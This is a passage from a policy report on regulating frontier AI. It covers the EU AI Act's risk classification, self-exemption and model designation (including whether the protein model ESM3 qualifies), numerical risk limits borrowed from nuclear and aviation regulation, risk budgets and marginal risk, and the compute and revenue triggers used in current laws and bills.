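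A large company could also try to stay below the trigger by splitting its work between two affiliates that each spend $600 million. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. That definition would help, but it might not cover an informal arrangement.

| Unit | Duties it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
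| Use | Accuracy, fairness and human review in a known setting | Behaviour that arises in training; uses that nobody foresaw |
| Model | Tests and safeguards for that model | Poor security at the company; small models that perform unusually well |
| Company | Security, staff vetting, internal use of models | A small developer with a dangerous model |

For frontier AI, the company is probably the best main unit to classify, provided the regulator can also designate a single model, whoever made it. That power adds little burden if the regulator seldom uses it, but it requires staff who would notice such a model.

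### Lists and general criteria

Companies can easily check a fixed list of regulated uses to see whether the rules apply to them, but the list goes out of date. General criteria can cover cases the legislature did not foresee, though they lead to more argument about what they mean. Individual designation can be precise because it deals with one case at a time, but the regulator has to find each case and justify its decision. The AI Act uses all three methods.

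Annex III of the EU AI Act lists particular high-risk uses of AI within sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the Commission can add a use that poses at least as much risk as those already listed.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the Act's general criterion for AI in products, under which the AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, those laws must require an outside body to check the product before sale.

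The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and narrowed this criterion. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore outside the class, unless its failure could open the doors between floors. A product that needs an outside check only because it might cause radio interference no longer meets the second condition.

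The duties for high-risk AI will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

Companies also need to know how the regulator interprets a list. The Act told the Commission to publish guidance with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out only on 19 May. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, notes that the draft treats the analysis and filtering of job applications as one high-risk process. Tools for lawyers are outside the high-risk class because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. The guidance will not be binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects national authorities to use it as a benchmark.

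### The exemption that providers grant themselves

The developer of a system on the Annex III list makes the first classification itself. Under Article 6(3), it can decide that the system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which are easiest to see in hiring software:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single format.
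- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by correcting the grammar of a rejection letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a recruiter who has become unusually strict, and does not replace the recruiter's judgment without proper human review.
- It prepares material for a later assessment, for example by translating applications.

Software that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, so most software that ranks job applicants does not qualify. A developer that claims the exemption must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system, and show the record to the authorities if they ask. It does not need anyone's approval. The July amendments did not change these rules.

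Self-classification requires few resources, and a regulator could not examine every hiring tool in Europe. But the developer controls much of the evidence. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose "as specified by the provider", so the wording of a product description can greatly affect how a system is classified.

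Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU has published no method for calculating the risk, so the developer also has some choice over how to do it. Suppose a tool wrongly hides one application in 1,000. The developer can report a 0.1% chance of harm to each applicant, which sounds small. If two million people apply through the tool in a year, a regulator could just as accurately report 2,000 people harmed. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose methods or adjust measurable features to reach a lower risk class.

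### Novel products and the medical-device classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I holds simple devices such as tongue depressors, which mostly need only good manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet controls specific to their type. Their makers usually have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III includes pacemakers and other devices whose failure could kill. Their makers normally have to prove that each device is safe and effective, often with clinical trials.

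A device with no equivalent on the market goes into Class III automatically, however harmless it seems. Since 1997, its maker has been able to request a lower class through the De Novo procedure by submitting evidence about the device's risks. The FDA decides whether the lighter controls of Class I or II would be enough. If so, it creates a new device type and specifies its controls. Makers of later products can then claim equivalence to the first device.

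In 2018 the FDA used this procedure for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. No similar device existed, so the software started in Class III. The FDA moved it to Class II and set out the testing that future products of this type would need.

Under the AI Act, a new use that is neither on the Annex III list nor part of a regulated product is not classed as high-risk until the Commission adds it to the list. If 100 new uses appear and five are dangerous, the EU's default lets those five go ahead, while the American default holds up the 95 harmless ones. The better choice depends on how much harm the five could do and how quickly the regulator can clear the rest.

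The American default would be unworkable for ordinary uses of AI because thousands of new uses appear every year. It is more practical for frontier models because there are few of them. But the FDA classifies a device by its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. A version of De Novo for frontier models would have to examine what the model can do, and the developer would have to show that it lacks the dangerous abilities that justify the upper class.

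### Designating a single model

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

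Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot wait until the run is over. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the model stays in the class.

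The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, which Carey (2025) summarizes in *Regulating Uncertainty*. They include the model's size, its training data and compute, its types of input and output, how autonomously it can act, and its reach in the EU, with 10,000 registered business users as a benchmark. Carey complains that the Act gives no weights for these criteria, so a company can't tell how a popular but mediocre model would compare with a powerful one that hardly anyone uses. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for an "overall assessment", which leaves the weighing to the Commission.

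Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Under Article 52, this route is open only for models that the Commission has designated individually. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold and whose first arguments failed has no comparable route, even if better evidence appears later.

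Reassessment is harder for older models because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that led the field in 2025 may no longer qualify in 2027. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better one comes out. A regulator should therefore check what an old model can do before removing it from its risk class.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work and the office's first enforcement actions but does not mention a designation, a qualified alert or a list, and neither does the Commission's earlier page on its enforcement powers. Neither page is a register of decisions, so these omissions are only weak evidence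 that the Commission has not designated a model or published the list. Still, unofficial reports of a designation deserve little trust until the Commission confirms them.

### Could the Commission designate ESM3?

ESM3 is a family of AI models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, lets anyone download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It offers the larger versions, of 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, only through its own service, with safety filters.

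In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should regulate models like ESM3 because they could help someone make a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps multiply. A group with a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps would succeed once in 128 attempts. Raising the chance to 60% at four of the steps would make that about once in 62.

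The percentages in this example are invented, and Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective. They acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools add little real risk. A protein model does not remove the serious obstacles of obtaining materials and working in a laboratory.

To be designated, ESM3 must first count as a general-purpose model, which the Act defines as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. ESM3 meets that standard. It can also generate new proteins, predict their structure and describe their function, which are arguably distinct tasks.

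The Commission would then have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, but Article 51 allows the Commission to designate models below it. Annex XIII would help the Commission make this finding, because it names biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider, so the legislators evidently had models of this kind in mind.

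The main counter-argument is that ESM3 is not general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a general-purpose model should have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train and be able to generate "language", or turn text into images or video. They explain that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. ESM3 works only with proteins. The guidelines exclude models built just to play chess or to simulate weather or physical systems, and a protein model looks much more like these than like a chatbot. If this reading is right, the Commission does not have to decide whether ESM3 poses systemic risk.

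The compute figure is also questionable. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version, which anyone can download. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the paper's 771 billion tokens, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, some 165 times less. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it belongs to that version, the downloadable one is well below even the 10^23 FLOP in the guidelines, and the stronger case on compute is for a version to which EvolutionaryScale already restricts access. EvolutionaryScale also removed viral sequences from the downloadable version's training data.

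Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. They want the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate the model and revise its guidelines to match. The Commission could do this without new legislation because the guidelines are not binding. But it would have to explain in court why a model that handles only proteins is general, and why being the best at protein design is equivalent to the broad abilities of the most advanced models.

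The counter-argument seems stronger under the present wording. A better solution is another of the paper's proposals, to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would be slow, but it would fix the actual gap. The case also confirms the weakness of company triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers only research into models with broad, human-like reasoning, so it would miss a protein model even at a company that spent $1 billion a year.

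### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Carey objects to the AI Act's category of systemic risk, a term from finance, where it refers to failures that spread from one institution to the whole system. The Act stretches the term to cover public health, democracy and much else, then sorts models into only two groups, those with systemic risk and those without. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard changes every time a company releases a better one. Carey argues that, in practice, developers end up deciding what the category means, because they carry out the risk assessments and help write the code of practice that explains them.

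Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, agree that the category is unclear but also find it too narrow. A modest model that many employers use could discriminate against job applicants across a whole economy, yet the Act applies the systemic-risk category only to the most advanced models. They prefer the test in the EU's Digital Services Act, which is based on reach and puts online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU into the top class.

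The counterargument is that a precise category would soon be wrong. Carey himself gives the example of EU fisheries policy, which regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, following the scientific advice of the time. Scientists later questioned the policy because catching the largest fish left a poorer breeding stock. Frontier AI changes much faster than fisheries do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, therefore wants the legal definition of a frontier model to evolve, and points out that the Commission can already change the AI Act's thresholds without a new law.

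Both sides are partly right. The law needs an open category because nobody can list in advance everything a frontier model might do, but companies still need to know what the category means today. The De Novo procedure shows how to meet both needs, since each decision adds a written device type that later applicants can rely on. The Commission could similarly clarify "systemic risk" gradually by publishing its reasons for every designation, every successful rebuttal and every release from the class.

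### Signs that classification is failing

A large number of self-exemptions is an early warning but proves little by itself. If developers register 1,000 hiring tools in the EU and exempt 800 of them, that may be because most hiring software only reformats documents. The authorities could check by examining a random sample of 50 exempt tools. If ten were high-risk, that would suggest that about 160 of the 800 exemptions were wrong. The sample would miss any developer that never registered, so the authorities would also have to compare the register with the products on sale.

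Companies may also redesign products to fit a lower class. This can be a success if, for instance, a developer removes automatic rejection from its software and leaves the decision to a recruiter, but not if only the description changes. The results should show which has happened. If recruiters follow a supposedly "preparatory" tool's ranking in 98% of cases, the tool is in effect making the decision. A cluster of model training runs just below the compute trigger would be similarly suspicious.

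A class that never changes is harder to notice than one that does, because no event draws attention to it. In the 1980s the FDA put all-metal hip implants in Class III, but a transitional rule let makers keep selling new versions by showing equivalence to older ones. In 2010, after many patients had needed a second operation, DePuy recalled a metal hip that had reached the market this way. The FDA did not require full evidence of safety and effectiveness until 2016.

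A fixed review date would help prevent this. The AI Act lets the Commission add conditions to the Article 6(3) exemption if there is reliable evidence that harmless systems are in the high-risk class, and the Commission must delete conditions if protection requires it. Either change depends on someone collecting the evidence. A regulator that reviews a class without changing it should publish its reasons, so that outsiders can tell it kept the class deliberately and not through neglect.

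## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A risk limit can specify how safe a model in the upper risk class has to be, which the classification alone does not. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such limits for decades, drawing on accident records and engineering data. A regulator of frontier AI has very little of either, so it must decide whether a numerical limit is still useful and what to use it for.

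### The parts of a limit

A usable limit specifies a harm, a population, a period and a probability. For example, a limit for AI might be that the chance of frontier AI enabling an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, must not exceed 1 in 10,000 in any calendar year. A rule that "AI must not cause a catastrophe" specifies only a vague harm, so nobody could tell whether a company had met it.

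The choice of population matters most for rare disasters. Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people in a country of 70 million. Each resident's yearly risk of dying this way is about 1 in 70 million, far below their risk of dying in a road accident. A limit on the risk to each person would easily allow this, but a limit on the event itself might not. A regulator of an industry that can kill many people at once therefore needs both kinds of limit.

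### The band between unacceptable and negligible

Many regulators set two risk thresholds. A risk above the higher one is unacceptable. A risk below the lower one is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator does not intervene. If the risk falls between the two, the company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The company can usually stop adding safety measures when the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces ALARP to a British law of 1974.

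Suppose a model in the middle band has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of one death every ten years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth £200,000 a year. The developer would have to buy it if it cost £300,000 a year, because that is not grossly more than the benefit, but probably not if it cost £20 million. Critics find the rule vague and say it can lead to harmful caution, but it gives a company that has met the upper limit a reason to keep improving.

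Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses this structure. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), as revised in January 2020, set the upper number for people outside a nuclear site at 1 in 10,000 a year (10^-4) and the lower one at 1 in a million (10^-6). Both are the risk that any one person dies because of accidents anywhere on the site. Koessler and colleagues mistakenly give them as figures per plant-year. A plant could have a serious accident once in 5,000 years and still meet the upper number if the wind usually carried the radiation away from any given neighbour. If a site has several reactors, their combined risk must stay under the same number, and operators often give each facility a share of it.

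ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps both numbers and has a separate pair for accidents that kill 100 people or more. A site's total risk of such accidents is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year, and inspectors should not press for improvements if it is below 1 in 10 million a year. The numbers guide inspectors and have no legal force of their own. An old plant can keep running above the upper number if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. A regulator of AI would need a similar rule for models that people already depend on when the limit takes effect.

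The draft also covers short periods of high risk. Suppose a developer switches off a model's safeguards for one week a year to test it, and the risk that week is 100 times higher than usual. The average risk over the year is only about three times higher than usual, which hides the dangerous week. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a case that relies only on averages or on the short duration, and to look for extra controls while the risk is high.

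### The data behind nuclear and aviation limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals limit the risk from reactors relative to the risks people already face. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The same limit applies to the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant, compared with the risk from all other causes of cancer. The commission estimated that accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year, so the first goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new rules, and does not test each plant against them.

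In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

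The unit makes this limit look stricter than it is. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year and only just met the limit for all 100 failures would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic failure each year.

| Limit | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear: death of one person off the site | Unacceptable above 10^-4 a year; broadly acceptable below 10^-6 | Risks in British industry |
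| UK nuclear: 100 or more deaths | Unacceptable above 10^-5 a year per site; little attention below 10^-7 | A judgement that large accidents need their own limit |
| US nuclear: prompt death of a person near a plant | About 5 × 10^-7 a year | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
| US aviation: each catastrophic type of failure | 10^-9 per flight hour | Past accidents, shared among about 100 failures |

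A one-in-a-billion failure is too rare to measure directly, so engineers calculate its probability from the failure rates of parts that fail more often. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, which can be wrong. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems at once.

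ONR says operators should base such calculations on records from their own facility, combined with records from similar facilities if their own are too few. Where neither exists, operators may use expert judgement, but must justify and document it. Calculations of the risk of a mass-casualty attack with a frontier model have to rely largely on expert judgement.

### A risk budget for frontier AI

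A regulator could divide a limit for the whole AI industry into shares, much as a nuclear operator divides a site's limit among its facilities. Suppose the chance that frontier AI enables a mass-casualty event must not exceed 10^-4 a year. Ten British nuclear sites would reach the same total if each were at ONR's upper number for accidents that kill at least 100 people. If ten AI developers each have four models in use, there are 40 models, and an equal share for each is:

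10^-4 ÷ 40 = 2.5 × 10^-6 a year

The regulator also assumes that five groups a year have the skill, money and intention to attempt such an attack. If a model raises each group's chance of success by *u*, it adds about 5*u* to the yearly chance of an attack. To stay within its share, *u* can be at most:

2.5 × 10^-6 ÷ 5 = 5 × 10^-7

Under this limit, a group that would succeed 10,000 times in 10 million attempts without the model could succeed at most 10,005 times with it. No practical experiment could detect that difference, so a certifier would have to rely on indirect evidence.

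| Input | Value in the example | How well anyone can estimate it | Effect if the true value is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | 40 | Well for companies' own services; poorly for downloaded copies | Each model's share falls to 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| Capable attackers a year | 5 | Poorly; intelligence agencies know of some and miss others | The allowance per attacker falls to 5 × 10^-8 |
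| Increase in each attacker's chance | At most 5 × 10^-7 | Not at all at this scale | The model uses ten times its share |

The chance of success without AI is not in the table, but a regulator would need it to interpret most studies. Suppose a trial finds that a model makes people 10% more likely to complete a dangerous task. If attackers would otherwise succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the model adds 10^-4, or 200 times the allowance. If they would succeed once in a million, it adds 10^-7, which is well within the allowance. The historical record doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because even 30 years without a successful attack would be consistent with a yearly chance anywhere between almost zero and about 10%.

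The calculation also assumes that every attacker uses all 40 models and gets additional help from each one. If each attacker used only one model, the total would be 2.5 × 10^-6, and the allowance would be 40 times stricter than necessary. But attackers would look for the most helpful model. A model that added 2 × 10^-5 to the chance of each of the five groups would use up the industry's budget by itself.

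Equal shares are simple but arbitrary, because they give a model with 1,000 users as much of the budget as one with 500 million. If an eleventh developer arrived with four models, every share would fall to about 2.3 × 10^-6, and some models already on sale might no longer comply. A regulator could avoid this by holding part of the budget in reserve. The reserve could also cover models from foreign developers that ignore the regulator.

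### Using a limit that nobody can measure

Koessler and colleagues agree that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They still want risk limits, mainly to help choose when a model needs extra safeguards. Once a limit is set, specialists map the ways a model's abilities could lead to the harm and estimate how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level of capability, which testers can check for, becomes the trigger for extra safeguards. The limit can also inform the decision about a particular model, but only alongside other considerations.

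One advantage of a common risk limit is consistency. Without one, a company might require strong safeguards against cyberattacks at a risk of one in a million, but against biological attacks only at one in 1,000, without noticing the difference. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could discover this by comparing risk estimates, without setting a limit. Their stronger argument is that the limit should be set in advance, because a company that has just spent $1 billion on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

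But setting a limit in advance gives the same company a reason to produce a lower estimate. If the limit is fixed at 10^-6, the company can still assume two attackers instead of five. An outside body should therefore produce the estimate, or at least choose the main assumptions.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly considered whether a model could cause great harm, and seldom how likely the harm was. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the cyber triggers from eight companies' published policies. These still describe what a model can do or the damage it could enable, and none gives the harm a numerical probability. Magic, a start-up, came close to giving one with a condition that a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical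 infrastructure.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the code normally divides models into measurable tiers, defined at least partly by what the models can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company then explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable.

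For cyberattacks, the first tier might cover models that can find known weaknesses in software, the second those that can discover new ones, and the third those that can break into a well-defended company without human help. A developer whose model is in the second tier would have to describe the safeguards it would need at the third and estimate when it will reach that tier.

The company must also add a safety margin in case testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, the model improves after the test, or attackers get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable with this margin included, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting sales, and assessed it again. It must also judge the overall risk, since several risks that are each just acceptable may be unacceptable together.

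A company has to settle its criteria at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It can revise them later, but must record what it changed and why. A company that redefines its top tier whenever a model approaches it is probably fitting its limit to its products, and the AI Office should be able to see this from the record.

The code's main gap is that it sets no common level of acceptable risk. It allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as numbers. One developer could accept a yearly risk of 10^-4 and another 10^-7, and both could write a reasonable justification. The AI Office can challenge either one's reasoning but has no official number to compare their risk levels with. The code also makes each company responsible for its own models, so nobody has to add up the risk from all 40 in the example.

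### Estimates from experts and networks

Jackson and colleagues want quantitative limits and propose using Bayesian networks to estimate the risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and conditions in which the probability of each depends on the ones leading to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the others change with it.

Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. In a simplified example with invented numbers, experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model would greatly help phishers. A company's yearly chance of a serious breach is 4% if the model greatly helps them and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall estimate is 1.6%. The regulator then runs a test that flags 80% of models that greatly help phishers and 10% of other models. If the test flags this model, the chance that it would greatly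 help phishers rises to 67%, and the estimated chance of a breach to 3%.

The method's assumptions are explicit, so a critic who doubts the 4% can replace it and see how much the answer changes. The method can also combine test results, crime statistics and opinions. Jackson and colleagues use it to track how risk changes and do not propose a definitive limit. Phishing is a favourable case for the method. It happens every day, so researchers can compare a network's predictions with what criminals achieve, which they cannot do for a mass-casualty attack.

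For those attacks, the main alternative is to survey experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the budget in the example above. With safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell to 0.4%. The remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points is still ten times the budget.

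Judging by these answers, a limit of 10^-4 may be far stricter than it sounds. A regulator that adopted it and believed the experts would have to stop the release of such models, even with these safeguards in place. However, the answers are opinions about an event with almost no precedents, so they cannot show that AI exceeds any limit.

### The objection of false precision

A figure such as 2.5 × 10^-6 looks like a measurement even when it comes from guesses. In the budget example, a plausible range might be one to 50 capable attackers a year, with the model adding between 10^-8 and 10^-4 to each one's chance of success. The model's yearly risk would then be anywhere from 10^-8 to 5 × 10^-3, which includes both negligible and alarming values. The regulator would learn almost nothing from a report that put the risk at 2.1 × 10^-6, just inside the limit. Better methods may not narrow the range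 soon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

A calculation can also leave out an important failure. In 2011 three reactors at Fukushima melted down after a tsunami much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. ONR's 2014 edition therefore requires operators of the most dangerous plants to study severe accidents however unlikely they seem, because the probability analysis may be "incorrect or incomplete". Under ONR's 2026 draft, inspectors who are unsure of a risk may focus on how bad the accident could be.

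But the uncertainty remains when people avoid numbers. Two people can both call a risk "low" without noticing that one means 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10 million. If each has to write down an estimate of the number of attackers, the disagreement becomes obvious and they can look for evidence about it.

The objection is convincing against using a risk limit as a strict test for each model. Almost no frontier model would pass if the regulator compared the limit with the top of the estimated range, and almost all would pass if it used the bottom. The objection is much less convincing against using a limit to choose triggers, compare safeguards or decide what to research, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful for these purposes. For example, if attackers' chance of success affects the result 100 times more than the number of models does, the regulator can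 put its research money into estimating that chance better.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The budget counts only a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with the tools people already have. Several companies use the same idea. In Jackson and colleagues' collection, for example, Amazon's critical cyber trigger applies only to help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This is sensible because blocking a model does not protect anyone if attackers can get the same help from a search engine.

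However, each release becomes one of the existing tools against which later models are compared, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers release 40 new models every year, and each adds 5 × 10^-7 to an attacker's chance of success beyond the tools available when it comes out. After five years, the 200 models have together added 10^-4. With five attackers a year, this raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by 5 × 10^-4, five times the industry's limit, even though every model stayed within its allowance.

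Models with downloadable weights make this worse, since nobody can recall the copies. Under the EU code, a developer does not have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but the exemption also means that one open release can remove the security duty from every less capable model.

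A regulator could instead measure all models against the tools available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2023, so that total risk could not rise unnoticed. This would be unfair in a different way, because earlier releases might use up the whole risk budget before a careful developer released its model, and blocking its model would not undo those releases.

The regulator therefore needs both comparisons. It can use marginal risk to judge whether stopping a particular model would prevent harm, and the fixed baseline to judge whether the industry has exceeded the limit. If the limit has been exceeded, the regulator can reduce everyone's allowance, restrict open releases of the most capable models or spend more on defences such as vaccines.

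### Why expertise cannot settle the level

ONR's draft treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public. Radiation is no more deadly to a neighbour than to an employee, but the limits differ partly because workers choose the job and are paid for it, while neighbours may get nothing in return. How much this should count is a question of fairness that more knowledge of reactors would not answer.

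Koessler and colleagues identify three such choices for AI: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. Suppose experts agree that a model would save 50 lives a year through better diagnosis, and their best estimate is that it has a one-in-a-million chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of 0.01 deaths a year, so a simple comparison strongly favours release. But if the experts can't rule out a 1-in-100 chance, the average could be 100 deaths a year, and the comparison would then favour withholding the model.

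Two people could accept all of these figures and still disagree about which one to use. One might use the best estimate because patients will certainly die without the model. The other might use the pessimistic figure because the victims of an attack never agreed to the risk, or because 10,000 deaths at once could damage a society more than the same number spread over 200 years.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, because a company that set it would be choosing how much risk to impose on other people for its own profit. Whether a regulator may set the limit without a decision by elected politicians is a separate legal question. Experts can estimate how many deaths a limit of 1 in 100,000 would prevent compared with one of 1 in 10,000, and which useful products it would delay, but they have no special authority to decide whether preventing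 those deaths justifies the delay.

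## Turning a risk limit into a number that can be checked

A developer can't directly measure a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, so the regulator has to convert the limit into a trigger that can be measured. Suppose specialists conclude that a model would use up its share of the allowed risk once it could guide a trained biologist through every step of making a known virus. Testers write 200 questions about those steps, and the specialists judge that a model that answers fewer than 120 correctly is still below the dangerous level. Every model that has reached 120 so far took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The regulator divides this by three as a safety margin and sets the trigger at 10^25 FLOP.

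The specialists may have picked the wrong ability, the questions may measure it badly, and later models may reach 120 with much less compute. That last error grows with time, so a trigger that was right when the law passed can be badly wrong a few years later.

### Choosing what to measure

Legal rules often use a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for what the lawmaker cares about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit. The limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely".

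A proxy can also stop working altogether. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Its drafters expected digital tape to take over, and they left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court later held that the Act did not cover an MP3 player that copied its files from a hard drive.

AI laws and proposals use five main proxies for danger:

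| Trigger | How well it tracks danger | When the figure is available | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less well as methods improve | Before training starts | Train more efficiently, or move compute to stages the law leaves out |
| Measured capability | Best, but only for dangers that testers thought of | After at least some training | Test badly or not at all |
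| Number of users | Well for everyday harms; poorly for attacks | After release | Sell through other companies, or keep the model in-house |
| Revenue | Poorly | After months of sales | Delay sales, or keep the model in-house |
| Development spending | Loosely, for the company as a whole | In budgets, then in accounts | Split the spending among several companies |

User numbers matter when each user faces a small chance of harm, such as from bad medical advice. They are a poor guide to the risk of a mass-casualty attack, which takes only one user. Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to meet its regulatory duties.

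Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to start from a policy's goals. A law can therefore use different triggers for different duties. Compute suits a duty to notify the regulator, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Spending suits duties that apply to the whole company, such as vetting staff. Measured capability is the best basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

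### The numbers in current laws and bills

| Law or bill | Trigger for models | Trigger for companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
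| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |

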